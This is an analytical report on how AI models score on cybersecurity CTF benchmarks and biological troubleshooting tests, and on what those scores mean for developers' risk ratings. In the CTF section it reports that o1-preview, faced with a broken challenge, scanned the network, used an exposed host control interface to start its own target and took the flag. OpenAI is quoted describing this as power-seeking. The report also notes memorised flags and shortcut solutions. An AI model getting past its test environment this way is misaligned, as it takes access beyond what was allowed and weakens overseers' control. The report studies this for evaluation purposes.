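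In a more suspicious case, the agent was working on one task but went to the website for another and returned that other task's flag. It had most likely remembered the address from its training data. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of the test, and suggested that this might explain why GPT models had done better on it than Gemini.

Removing the nine tasks barely changes the result. Even if the agent solved all nine in the main experiment, it solved 72 of the other 76, which is still 95%. However, the check detects only memorised flags. People publish step-by-step solutions to picoCTF challenges, and a model that had read them could solve a task quickly without remembering the flag.

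GPT-4o's rise from 26 solved tasks to 79, with the same training data throughout, is the better evidence that the improvement was real. Some of the gain may be better recall of published solutions, but the scaffold still caused it.

That gap matters most when interpreting low scores. Gemini 1.0 had looked like a weak hacker when it solved 24 of 81 tasks in Google DeepMind's test. Palisade did not retest it, so nobody knows how much higher it could have scored. But a tester who stopped at GPT-4o's first result would have concluded that the model could solve fewer than a third of these tasks, when it could solve nearly all of them.

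Turtayev and colleagues declared InterCode-CTF saturated and recommended harder tests. They also wrote that models had surpassed the high-school level, but no students took the test under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether the agent beat a human baseline. "High school" describes who the challenges were meant for. InterCode-CTF is still useful for testing weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it for small models that run on local hardware, which still have room for improvement.

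### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's set covers high-school, collegiate and professional challenges, sorted by the level of skill an in-house security expert judged each one to need. The main types are web exploitation, reverse engineering, binary and network exploitation, and cryptography. Solving a collegiate or professional challenge has to take at least two chained steps, and copying a textbook example must not be enough. OpenAI waived this rule for the high-school challenges in its 2024 tests. The model works on Kali Linux, a version of Linux with built-in security tools.

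The scores below come from OpenAI's system cards, starting with the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) and ending with the *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025). Each score is the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in the number of attempts shown.

| Model | Date of card | Attempts | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
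| o1-mini | September 2024 | 12 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, near-final | September 2024 | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final | September 2024 | 12 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, new method | December 2024 | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| o3 | April 2025 | best 12 of 16 | 89% | 68% | 59% |
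| o4-mini | April 2025 | best 12 of 16 | 80% | 55% | 41% |

OpenAI changed the test between models. GPT-4o had up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, and the o1 models and o3-mini had up to 60. GPT-4o's set had 172 challenges, but OpenAI said only that the later sets had more than a hundred. By January 2025, OpenAI had fixed a few challenges (under 10% of the set) that had failed to start or had other bugs, and it reprinted older scores "for reference only".

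In April 2025, OpenAI began running 16 attempts and scoring the best set of 12. If it chose the best 12 separately for each challenge, a single success in the 16 would be enough to count the challenge as solved. A challenge that a model solves in 5% of attempts would then have a 56% chance of counting as solved, up from 46% with 12 attempts.

The three rows for o1-preview show how much such details can matter. In September 2024, OpenAI published high-school scores of 26.7% for a near-final version and 43% for the final one. In December, it retested o1-preview with what it called an "updated evaluation methodology". OpenAI described the new results as differing slightly from the old ones, although the professional score had more than doubled and the collegiate score had risen from 0% to 25%.

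Small differences between rows from different cards therefore mean little. The overall rise is too large for the method to explain. On professional challenges, the best score rose from 1% in August 2024 to 59% eight months later. OpenAI attributed o3 and o4-mini's improvement over earlier reasoning models to better use of tools and long attempts.

### What a captured flag proves

Models sometimes did better on professional challenges than on collegiate ones, as o1-mini did in September 2024. OpenAI explained that the professional group was much larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. According to every published solution, one challenge required an advanced programming technique, but a simple one worked. The levels describe how hard the intended solution is for a person, so they may not match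 the difficulty for a model that finds a different solution.

In an extreme case, o1-preview captured a flag without solving the challenge. A fault in OpenAI's test system had stopped the target machine from starting. The model searched the network, found that a configuration mistake had exposed the controls of the computer hosting the test, and used them to start its own version of the target and print the flag. The automatic marker would have counted this as a success. OpenAI said the behaviour was harmless and that its security did not depend on the part the model had got around. It also saw elements of power-seeking in the behaviour, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible.

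A high score is therefore hard to interpret, because an unplanned route to the flag may show more skill than the intended one or only that the test has a flaw. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* raises the same problem for training. One project it describes trained agents on 486 successful attempts at CTF challenges and improved their results by up to 11.6 percentage points. The flag was the only evidence that those attempts were good, so the agents may have learned shortcuts as well as skills. Developers can also now train directly on this kind of exercise, so progress on CTF tests may partly reflect practice at CTFs.

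### Why one high-school score was 95% and the other 46%

Any difference in difficulty between the two sets must lie within the categories they share, rather than in the mix of subjects. More than a third of Palisade's 85 tasks were about general skills, which OpenAI's set does not list as a category. But counting only the four categories that both sets share, Palisade's agent solved 42 of 44 tasks, still 95%.

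The number and length of attempts can't explain the gap either, because o1 had 12 attempts of up to 60 rounds, while Palisade's agent had five of 30 turns. Both worked on Kali Linux.

GPT-4o took both tests, so its scores offer a rough way to separate the remaining explanations. With ten attempts, it solved 19% of OpenAI's high-school challenges and 51% of InterCode-CTF in Palisade's simplest set-up. That set-up was cruder than OpenAI's, with ten actions per attempt compared with 30 rounds, so the most likely reason for the higher score is that Palisade's tasks were easier. The better scaffold then raised GPT-4o's score on the same tasks from 51% to 93%. On this estimate, easier tasks account for somewhat less than half of the gap between 19% and 93%, and better elicitation accounts for the rest.

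The estimate is crude. The two groups may have tested different versions of GPT-4o, and nobody outside OpenAI can run Palisade's agent on OpenAI's challenges. But other signs suggest that o1 could have done better than 46%. It scored below its predecessor, o1-preview, and OpenAI attributed most of the difference to o1-preview being better at following instructions. METR had also attributed most of o1's failures on other computer tasks to problems like misused tools. Palisade's ablation shows how much such errors can lower a score, since the agent solved eight fewer tasks when it no longer had to give its commands in a fixed format.

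Turtayev and colleagues wrote that their result contradicted earlier work, including the GPT-4o card, that suggested leading models could not do cybersecurity. The result undercuts the low scores. It does much less to undermine OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4o did not advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities enough to count as a Medium risk, because a model can be good at school exercises and still be of little use against a real company's network.

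### The level that counted

OpenAI stated in its system cards for o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini that the high-school challenges were "not used in any risk evaluations". So o1's cybersecurity rating of Low did not depend on whether its true score on them was 46% or 95%. The headroom that mattered was in the professional-level challenges, of which o1 solved 13%.

Palisade's result also matters for the professional challenges, because poor elicitation could have lowered those scores too. A new method OpenAI introduced in December 2024 more than doubled o1-preview's professional score. A developer that relies on a low score to rule out danger needs a wide margin for this kind of error, and with a score of 13%, OpenAI probably had one.

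By April 2025, the margin was much smaller. o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges. OpenAI concluded that neither o3 nor o4-mini was High in cybersecurity because they did not do well enough on those challenges and could not complete an attack on its cyber range, an emulated network, without being given part of the solution code. OpenAI does not say what professional score would have been high enough, but it must have been above 59%.

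In July 2025, OpenAI rebuilt the set with more recent challenges and removed tasks that were trivial or did not test meaningful skills, so the new scores are not comparable with the old. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's CTF challenges in August 2025, less than half of o3's score on the professional challenges in April. Despite the lower score, GPT-5 was no weaker at hacking than o3. The security company Pattern Labs, whose tests OpenAI published in the GPT-5 card, found that GPT-5 solved several challenges o3 had failed. GPT-5 completed 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

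The rebuilt set soon left less room to measure improvement. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming work, scored 76%. OpenAI credited a feature that lets the model keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Earlier models had often failed on long tasks when the window filled up. As with Palisade's agent, much of the gain came from how the model worked through a task.

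In the same card, OpenAI stopped reporting the high-school and collegiate levels, saying that capabilities had risen and that it was investing in more rigorous tests. This had little effect on safety decisions, because the high-school level had never counted towards one. It did end a public record of progress, though the July rebuild had already made earlier and later scores hard to compare.

According to OpenAI, professional challenges follow pre-scripted attack paths and test technical skills in isolation. They leave out much of what a real campaign needs, such as deceiving people, avoiding detection and adapting to defenders. OpenAI therefore treated strong results on CTFs, on a test of flaws in real web applications and on the cyber range as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so these tests could rule out that rating but not establish it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% was strong,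 but OpenAI still judged the model to be below High.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model was a successor to those discussed above. A test that could only rule out High was of little use for more capable models after that.

Models soon reached the top of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported only professional challenges. OpenAI did not run them on GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power for each answer, because GPT-5.5 had already "saturated this evaluation". By then the open question was whether the model was Critical. To rule that out, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for serious flaws in widely used, well-defended software, and it could not turn any into a working attack of critical severity.

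In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that most of its original challenges were fully saturated, and that it had replaced them with 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved even with a large amount of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the next family, scored 96.7% on the new set.

Choosing challenges because one model failed them is a quick way to get a low starting score, but that score is partly luck. Some challenges were chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex had a bad run or a particular blind spot, and a new model of equal ability would do better on them. This exaggerates the improvement from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol, though it could hardly account for all of it. The new set could still rank the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, against older models, but a successor to Sol could improve on Sol's score by only about two challenges.

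## ProtocolQA and tests of laboratory protocols

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability entirely on a computer, but a biological attack would also require hands-on laboratory skills, which OpenAI said in 2024 its models could not replace. Testing that claim properly takes a laboratory, volunteers and months of work, so developers used an easier substitute. They gave a model a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, told it that the experiment had gone wrong, and asked what to change.

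The best-known test of this kind is ProtocolQA, one of the eight parts of LAB-Bench. The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in July 2024 to measure how useful AI could be to working biologists. For each ProtocolQA question, FutureHouse introduced an error into a published protocol and described the bad result of following it. The model picks the fix from a list. An equivalent question about baking would give a bread recipe that says to dissolve the yeast in boiling water, report that the dough did not rise, and list several suggested changes.

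Human experts scored about 79% on ProtocolQA with the help of the internet. In September 2024, GPT-4o scored 57% and a near-final version of o1-preview scored 75%. OpenAI reported 81% for the final version. With 108 questions, the margin of error on scores like these is about eight points, so o1-preview performed about as well as the experts.

### When a failure is reassuring

Unlike the high-school hacking challenges, ProtocolQA counted towards a safety rating. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for biological risk, one level below High. At the time, High meant that a model could help someone with basic training. The company was still developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests as early indicators of practical skill: ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios (also part of LAB-Bench), and a private test of little-known practical details.

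Luca Righetti, then at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded LAB-Bench, doubted that these tests could support OpenAI's conclusion. He argued that a test rules out danger only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. ProtocolQA was probably easy enough, but o1-preview had not failed it.

Cloning Scenarios had the opposite problem, because a model could fail every question and still be a good laboratory coach. The questions ask for the outcome of long procedures for copying and joining pieces of DNA. FutureHouse designed them to find out whether a model could assist professional biologists, and some biological threats involve no DNA work of this kind. o1-preview scored 39.4% (13 of the 33 public questions), while experts scored 60%. But the experts needed specialised software and typically spent 10 to 60 minutes on a question. Righetti concluded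 that he could not tell whether o1-preview was High, and he was not sure that OpenAI could either.

His argument shows that OpenAI was relying more on its general view of laboratory work than on the scores it published. OpenAI's rating could still have been right, since o1-preview could have matched the experts on ProtocolQA and been of little use to a novice.

### The US and UK test of o1

The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the full o1 model shortly before its release in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both assessed its biological abilities, but UK AISI chose not to publish its findings. US AISI used five parts of LAB-Bench.

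| Part | Skill | Questions | o1 compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Fixing laboratory protocols | 108 | Below |
| SeqQA | Working with DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Below, but close when given software tools |
| Cloning Scenarios | Planning how to copy and join DNA | 33 | Below, but level on a majority vote |
| FigQA | Reading figures in papers | 181 | Below |
| TableQA | Reading tables in papers | 244 | Level |

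The ProtocolQA result looks inconsistent with OpenAI's, in which o1-preview had matched the experts three months earlier. Scoring may explain some of the difference. LAB-Bench lets test-takers decline questions, and FutureHouse's experts had done so. US AISI made the models answer every question, then raised the experts' scores by what they would be expected to gain from guessing on the questions they had skipped. An expert who skipped 20 of 100 questions, with four options each, would gain five points. The institutes also tested an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, and they had little time to work around this.

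The experts had used software for SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios, so US AISI gave the models a programming environment with biology packages. This raised o1's SeqQA score substantially but its Cloning Scenarios score only slightly. Asking each question 20 times and taking the most common answer helped more with cloning. Unlike pass@k, a majority vote gives no credit for one lucky correct answer, and a user can take one without knowing the right answer. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and spreads its other choices evenly over four wrong ones, the right option will usually get the most votes. If it picks one wrong option more often than the right one, the vote will usually return that wrong option. The result is also imprecise, because with 33 questions the margin of error around a score of 60% is 17 points.

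US AISI remained uncertain how these results translated into real-world risk. It wrote that multiple-choice tests are most informative when a model falls far short of trained experts. Once a model reaches their level, it wrote, evaluators need studies of people doing laboratory work with the model's help.

Within a year, multiple-choice LAB-Bench was of little further use for measuring the strongest models. In June 2025, Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests, including ProtocolQA, SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios, but left out human scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the human scores, which showed that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Models later surpassed the human level on Cloning Scenarios,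 according to *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), although the paper repeats FutureHouse's original caveats about how human performance was measured.

### Taking away the list of answers

In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI made ProtocolQA open-ended by removing the answer options from its 108 multiple-choice questions, so the model had to write the fix itself. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to take the new version. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score, which treats their most common response as the group's answer, was 57%.

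Every o1 model scored below 42%. The best one scored eight points higher than GPT-4o, so the test could still measure progress. OpenAI's reasoning models had gone from matching the experts to scoring below the typical expert on the same protocols with the same planted errors.

The change of format hurt people too. Suppose a scientist can work out the fix unaided on 42% of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Their multiple-choice score would be

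0.42 + 0.58/4 = 56.5%

FutureHouse's experts scored 79%. They were different people and had internet access, so the comparison is loose, but a good part of the remaining 22 points probably came from the answer options, because recognising a good explanation is easier than thinking of one, for both models and people.

US AISI's tests support this. It turned 200 SeqQA questions, 40 from each of five categories, into free-response questions with a single correct answer. o1 and most of the other models did worse on these than on the multiple-choice versions, except in the category where they had to count the fragments an enzyme would cut a piece of DNA into. The options had given little help there, because the answer depends on finding the cutting sites.

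Free-response answers can be marked too strictly. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the key had 379. Multiple-choice options would have let the model correct this error, which would ruin few experiments. ProtocolQA's written answers are even harder to mark, because a scientist may propose a fix that would work but is not in the key. OpenAI does not explain in its cards for o1, o3 or Astra how it marks these answers.

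### Two years below the experts

The open-ended version of ProtocolQA has remained unsaturated for longer than nearly every other test of its generation, at least in the sense that no model has reached the experts' consensus.

| Model | Date of card | Score on open-ended ProtocolQA | Expert scores OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1 | December 2024 | Below 42% | Median 42%, consensus 57% |
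| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below 42%, except one version of o3 between 42% and 54% | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Below 54% | Consensus 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 41.4%, or 45.4% counting refusals as successes | 80th percentile 54% |

The figures in the expert column vary, although OpenAI describes a baseline from 19 PhD scientists in all four cards. In December 2024, it gave their consensus score as 57%. OpenAI (2025) gave it as 54% in the card for o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI repeated that figure for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 54% is the score of the 80th-percentile expert and the indicative threshold.

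A group's consensus is not the same measure as a strong individual's score. Both could be 54% by coincidence, or OpenAI may have corrected a label. The change has made no difference so far because no model has scored close to 54%, but a model that scored 55% would be above the line in the later cards and below it in the first. The 80th percentile of 19 people is also roughly the score of the fourth- or fifth-best scientist, so one or two recruits could have moved it by several points.

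Reed and colleagues used a published checklist for chemical and biological evaluations to assess how well OpenAI had reported the test in its o3 system card. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and Reed and colleagues praised it for making clear that it had changed the format. But none of the three developers they examined had stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions.

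Astra's score of 41.4% is surprisingly low. A helpful-only version of o3 with web browsing had beaten the 42% median almost a year and a half earlier, in April 2025, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Refusals explain some of the shortfall. Counting them as successes gives an upper bound of 49 of the 108 questions, still nine short of the threshold.

The converted questions are a more probable cause of the models' slow progress on the test than a general weakness at troubleshooting. Astra scored well above the 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from unpublished protocols. FutureHouse wrote the ProtocolQA questions to be answered with the options in view, and without the options some may have several reasonable answers, of which the key accepts only one. The experts' scores fit this explanation, since a scientist better than four fifths of the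 group got only 54%. If it is right, models could stay below the expert baseline for years because of how the questions are written, and the test would appear to have room to measure further progress when it had stopped measuring much.

### Does a low score still rule anything out?

Righetti's two conditions also apply to the open-ended version. That version is easier than coaching a novice in one respect, because the model gets the full protocol and a clear account of the result, and the protocol's error is one that OpenAI calls egregious. A real novice may not know which step went wrong and may describe the result badly.

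In another respect, the test is harder than helping a novice in practice, because it accepts only one answer. A novice can try one suggestion, report the outcome and ask for the next, so a model that names the right fix third would still be useful. Models propose several errors by default, so Laurent and colleagues, in their own test, told them to return only the most important one.

The larger problem is the threshold itself. Reed and colleagues describe a score below the expert baseline as a natural point for ruling out risk, and developers often use it that way. That makes sense if only an expert's help would be dangerous. But a model need not outscore four out of five experienced scientists to help a novice, and Astra's 41.4% is about the median score of the 19. A model that diagnoses failed experiments this well has not clearly failed a test of whether it could help someone who has never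 run one.

Despite this result, OpenAI treated Astra as High capability in biology as a precaution. Astra was above the indicative thresholds on the other three tests for that level. This was sensible, because one low score among several high ones on rule-out tests is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Epoch AI's Ho and Berg raised a different objection: a real actor could look up the correct protocol. This is a fair criticism of ProtocolQA as FutureHouse wrote it, because the errors are in altered copies of published text, and anyone who found the original could compare the two. But a novice whose experiment has failed often has the right protocol and has carried it out badly, and comparing texts would not reveal a spilled sample or a badly set machine. ProtocolQA's planted errors stand in for such mistakes, so the objection weakens the test as a simulation more than it weakens the case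 for measuring troubleshooting. FutureHouse's experts had the internet and still missed about a fifth of the questions, so searching did not always lead them to the right answer, even though they knew what to search for.

The one o3 score above the median came from a version with web access, which affects how to interpret it. The model may have reasoned better with good references, found the original protocols, or found the answers. An attacker could benefit from the first two, but the third would be contamination. OpenAI warned in the same card that, because ProtocolQA had been public for months, models might have learned something from online discussion of it even if they could not retrieve the answers directly.

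That warning would matter more if models passed the test. A model that falls short despite having seen some of the material gives slightly stronger evidence of a limit than one that has never seen it. The concern would become serious if a later model crossed 54%, since OpenAI would have to work out whether the score came from troubleshooting skill or from earlier exposure to the test.

### BioLP-bench

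Ivanov's BioLP-bench, also from 2024, is similar in format to the open-ended ProtocolQA. The model reads a protocol and, without answer options, has to find a mistake that would make the experiment fail. In OpenAI's December 2024 tests, o1-preview scored 36% and two versions of o1 scored 33% to 34%, just short of the published expert average of 38.4% and 13 to 16 points above GPT-4o.

It did not hold for long. By August 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had beaten the human baseline.

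Ivanov has pointed out that ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench often give different results, even though they measure much the same skill. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA and GPT-4o scored 53%, but on BioLP-bench they scored 7.1% and 17%. Guessing does not explain the difference between the tests. Corrected for blind guessing among four options, the ProtocolQA scores become about 31% and 37%, so GPT-4o's score is still only about a fifth higher than Claude's on that test, compared with more than double on BioLP-bench.

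Righetti replied that the tests look more consistent when each model is compared with the experts. o1-preview and the experts both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, as one would expect if BioLP-bench were the harder test. That could explain o1-preview's scores, but not the gap between the two older models. Claude and GPT-4o scored nearly the same on ProtocolQA, while GPT-4o scored far higher on BioLP-bench, so a developer that ran only one test would have judged their relative troubleshooting ability differently depending on which it chose. The expert baselines also differ, because Ivanov could afford only graduate students while FutureHouse used PhD-level scientists.

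### The successor to LAB-Bench

LABBench2, made by some of the people behind LAB-Bench, came out in spring 2026 and has about 1,900 tasks. Laurent and colleagues gave three reasons for replacing LAB-Bench: it used multiple choice to make marking easy, it was written around the limits of 2024 models, and later models had nearly saturated some parts of it or outperformed people on them.

ProtocolQA2 has 125 questions. Contracted experts planted an error in each protocol that would unambiguously ruin the result. The protocols are longer and more complex than before, and some had never been published, which partly answers the objection about looking things up. In some questions the model has to find the error in a document laid out like the published version, such as a PDF, rather than in a short extract. The cloning part changed more. It replaces multiple-choice questions about a procedure with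 14 tasks in which the model designs the whole procedure and a program simulates the design to check whether it would work.

Laurent and colleagues tested leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models scored 26 to 46 points lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Scores fell partly because the models could no longer gain points by guessing, and partly because the material was harder and they had to find information themselves. For instance, they read a figure well when given it, but did much worse when they first had to find the right paper and the figure within it.

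The new test therefore has room to measure progress, but a developer would also need a human baseline to use it in a safety decision. Laurent and colleagues compared the models with one another and with their scores on the old test, but published no new human baseline. Until scientists take ProtocolQA2, a low score cannot show whether a model is worse than experts or whether experts would score low too.

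## OpenAI's biological threat questions and the decision to treat models as High capability

ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench use ordinary laboratory protocols. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, to write two private tests about biological threats. One has long-form questions about planning a threat, and the other has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how. OpenAI later added a troubleshooting test and several tests on designing proteins and DNA. In July 2025 it began to treat its strongest models as High capability in biology, although no model had just crossed a new threshold on any of OpenAI's own tests.

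### The long-form questions

OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The long-form questions cover all five and require full written answers. A version of o1-preview without safety training grades each answer against a detailed rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. OpenAI checked the model's grades against the judgement of a trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and the grader.

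An automatic grader lets OpenAI test many versions of a model, which would be slow and expensive with human markers. But OpenAI has not published how often the grader and the expert agreed. The grader was also closely related to the models it marked, so it could make the same mistakes and miss a false claim that the rubric did not cover.

In December 2024, versions of o1, o1-preview and o1-mini without safeguards did well on the four stages after ideation, often far better than GPT-4o. All the models did poorly on ideation, but this was only limited reassurance, because an attacker who already has a plan doesn't need help with that stage.

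A rubric score doesn't show whether a model's answer is better than a specialist's, so OpenAI also asked 46 biologists to compare models' answers with human experts' answers to the same questions. For each pair, the biologists chose the more accurate answer, the one that was easier to understand and the one whose procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. The human answers came from an earlier study of GPT-4o, in which the experts could use the internet. OpenAI drew each one at random from the three best and formatted it to hide differences in style.

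The version of o1 without safeguards won 75% of the comparisons with experts on accuracy, 69% on understanding and 80% on ease of execution. A win rate of 50% would mean that it was level with them. GPT-4o was already competitive with the experts on all three measures before reasoning models arrived.

A win rate measures which of two answers looks better, and both may be wrong. The biologists also judged ease of execution by reading the answers, without trying the procedures. Suppose, with invented figures, that o1's answers work 70% of the time at each of the four practical stages. If the stages are independent, all four would work only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time. If the experts' answers were even worse, o1 could win most comparisons and still usually fail to get a novice through all four stages.

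OpenAI also gave six biologists a week with o1 to answer the long-form questions. All six said it sped up their searches, but only two said it was significantly helpful for finding information they would not have found online. The model sometimes gave them incorrect details. These results suggest that o1 saved experts time more than it supplied skills they lacked.

### "Saturation" at 20%

In early 2025 OpenAI ran the questions on deep research, a model that searches the web and writes reports. A version without safeguards scored above 20% in every category, and OpenAI wrote that the test was reaching saturation. In April it wrote the same about o3 and o4-mini, again reporting only that the versions without safeguards scored above 20% in every category. The released models refused the operational questions.

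The 20% score is a minimum for the weakest category, and the other scores could be much higher, so it doesn't show that the test was far from saturation. The o1 models had already done well on four of the five stages and badly on ideation. By April 2025 the strongest models no longer clearly failed at any stage, and OpenAI noted that they seemed able to combine information across all five.

The test is therefore best described as saturated in the sense that scores crossed a decision line. It had helped rule out danger because models failed at some step in the sequence, and they no longer did. OpenAI has never said that 20% was its cutoff, but it used the figure for three successive releases, which suggests that it was. Its explanation did not depend on scores being close to 100%.

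OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still includes the long-form questions, without the 20% figure. By the time of GPT-5.2, OpenAI had dropped them and kept four tests of laboratory troubleshooting: the open-ended ProtocolQA, a virology test, the tacit-knowledge test and the newer TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose these tests on the hypothesis that learning laboratory skills, especially unwritten ones, is one of the main obstacles for a novice. If that is wrong, and planning or obtaining materials matters more, the four tests measure the wrong thing.

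### The tacit-knowledge test

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people rarely write down. OpenAI and Gryphon's test of it has 60 four-option multiple-choice questions covering all five stages of threat creation. Some depend on facts that an outsider could learn only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others are about faults that only someone who has tried the procedure would recognise. OpenAI has never published the questions, which protects the test from contamination.

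OpenAI has used three expert baselines for this test. The median expert scored 57%, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. The consensus score is much higher because experts who are wrong often choose different wrong options.

| Model | Date of card | Result on the tacit-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Above the median, below the consensus |
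| o3 | April 2025 | Above the 80th percentile, below the consensus |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Above the 80th percentile, below o3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63.3%, or 90.0% counting refusals as correct |

OpenAI set its indicative threshold for this test at the consensus score of 80%. On TroubleshootingBench and the virology test, it uses the score of the 80th-percentile expert. By that standard, o3 would have crossed the threshold here in April 2025. OpenAI first reported an unadjusted score above the consensus a year later, for GPT-5.5 Pro. That model answered 49 of the 60 questions correctly, one more than it needed to reach 80%. With 60 questions, the margin of error at that level is about ten points, so chance could easily explain the crossing.

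Refusals complicate the latest result. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, and its adjusted score, which counts refusals as successes, corresponds to 54. This implies that it refused 16 questions and got six wrong. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, leaves out refused questions when it scores Astra on SecureBio's own tests. By that method Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%. To reach 80% of the full set, it would have needed to answer ten of the 16 refused questions correctly, and random guessing would have given it about four. So Astra is probably above the threshold, unless the questions it refused were much harder for it.

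By July 2026, OpenAI suspected that the test was saturated, because Terra had scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5. It was considering retiring the test by September. All three kinds of headroom are nearly gone on this test. Models have scored above both the experts and the decision line, and Astra's successor could improve by only about six to eight questions.

### TroubleshootingBench

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench, which asks about failed experiments, as ProtocolQA does, but uses procedures that are not online. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions on each protocol, introducing a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying it out and describing the failed result.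 Other experts reviewed the questions. The final set has 156 questions on 52 protocols, and the model answers in its own words.

This design addresses the complaint that a model or an attacker could look up the original protocol and compare. It also replaces ProtocolQA's egregious errors with the kind of mistake people make in the lab, such as mixing a sample badly. Scientists have to put their tacit knowledge into words to write the questions, so the test may still miss skills they can't describe.

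Twelve other scientists with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Because only 12 people took it, instead of 19, this threshold is even less precise than the one for ProtocolQA.

GPT-5 had the highest score when the test came out, one percentage point ahead of o3. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, below GPT-5.5's score. In September, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if refusals count as successes. If the refused questions were left out, its score would be about 57%.

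OpenAI now believes that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it. Models have certainly passed its decision threshold, but about half the scale remains above their scores. OpenAI's evidence was that GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5, though it thought this could also be noise. With 156 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two models scoring near 48% is about 11 points. More questions would show whether newer models are improving by less than that. If they have stopped improving, the answer key may be too narrow, as ProtocolQA's may be, and more questions of the same kind would not help.

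### Tests for the Critical level

By 2026, OpenAI was already treating its strongest models as High in biology and was assessing whether they were Critical. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole cycle of engineering one without human help. OpenAI tests for this level with harmless substitute tasks that measure whether a model can design biological molecules or predict their behaviour.

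In April 2026, OpenAI reported two tests for GPT-5.5, one on proteins and one on DNA. In the protein test, the model has to identify the only one of five similar proteins that worked in the laboratory. All five were designed to attach to the same spot on a target, and structure-prediction software rates them all highly. In the DNA test, the model designs sequences to attract proteins that control genes, and OpenAI counts how often the model's designs beat those of Ledidi, a free design program.

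OpenAI added a test on AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, in which the model predicts how well modified versions of the virus's shell will package DNA. For Astra it added three more tests, based on unpublished laboratory data. The model has to predict how mutations affect the human protein SHP2, how readily certain animal viruses enter cells, and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra (best version) |
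|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binding | 50%, later 30% | 0.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| DNA design | 80%, later 90% | 13.8% | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| AAV packaging | 0.60 | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 function | 0.60 | not reported | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Virus cell entry | 0.75 | not reported | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | not reported | not reported | 12.58 |

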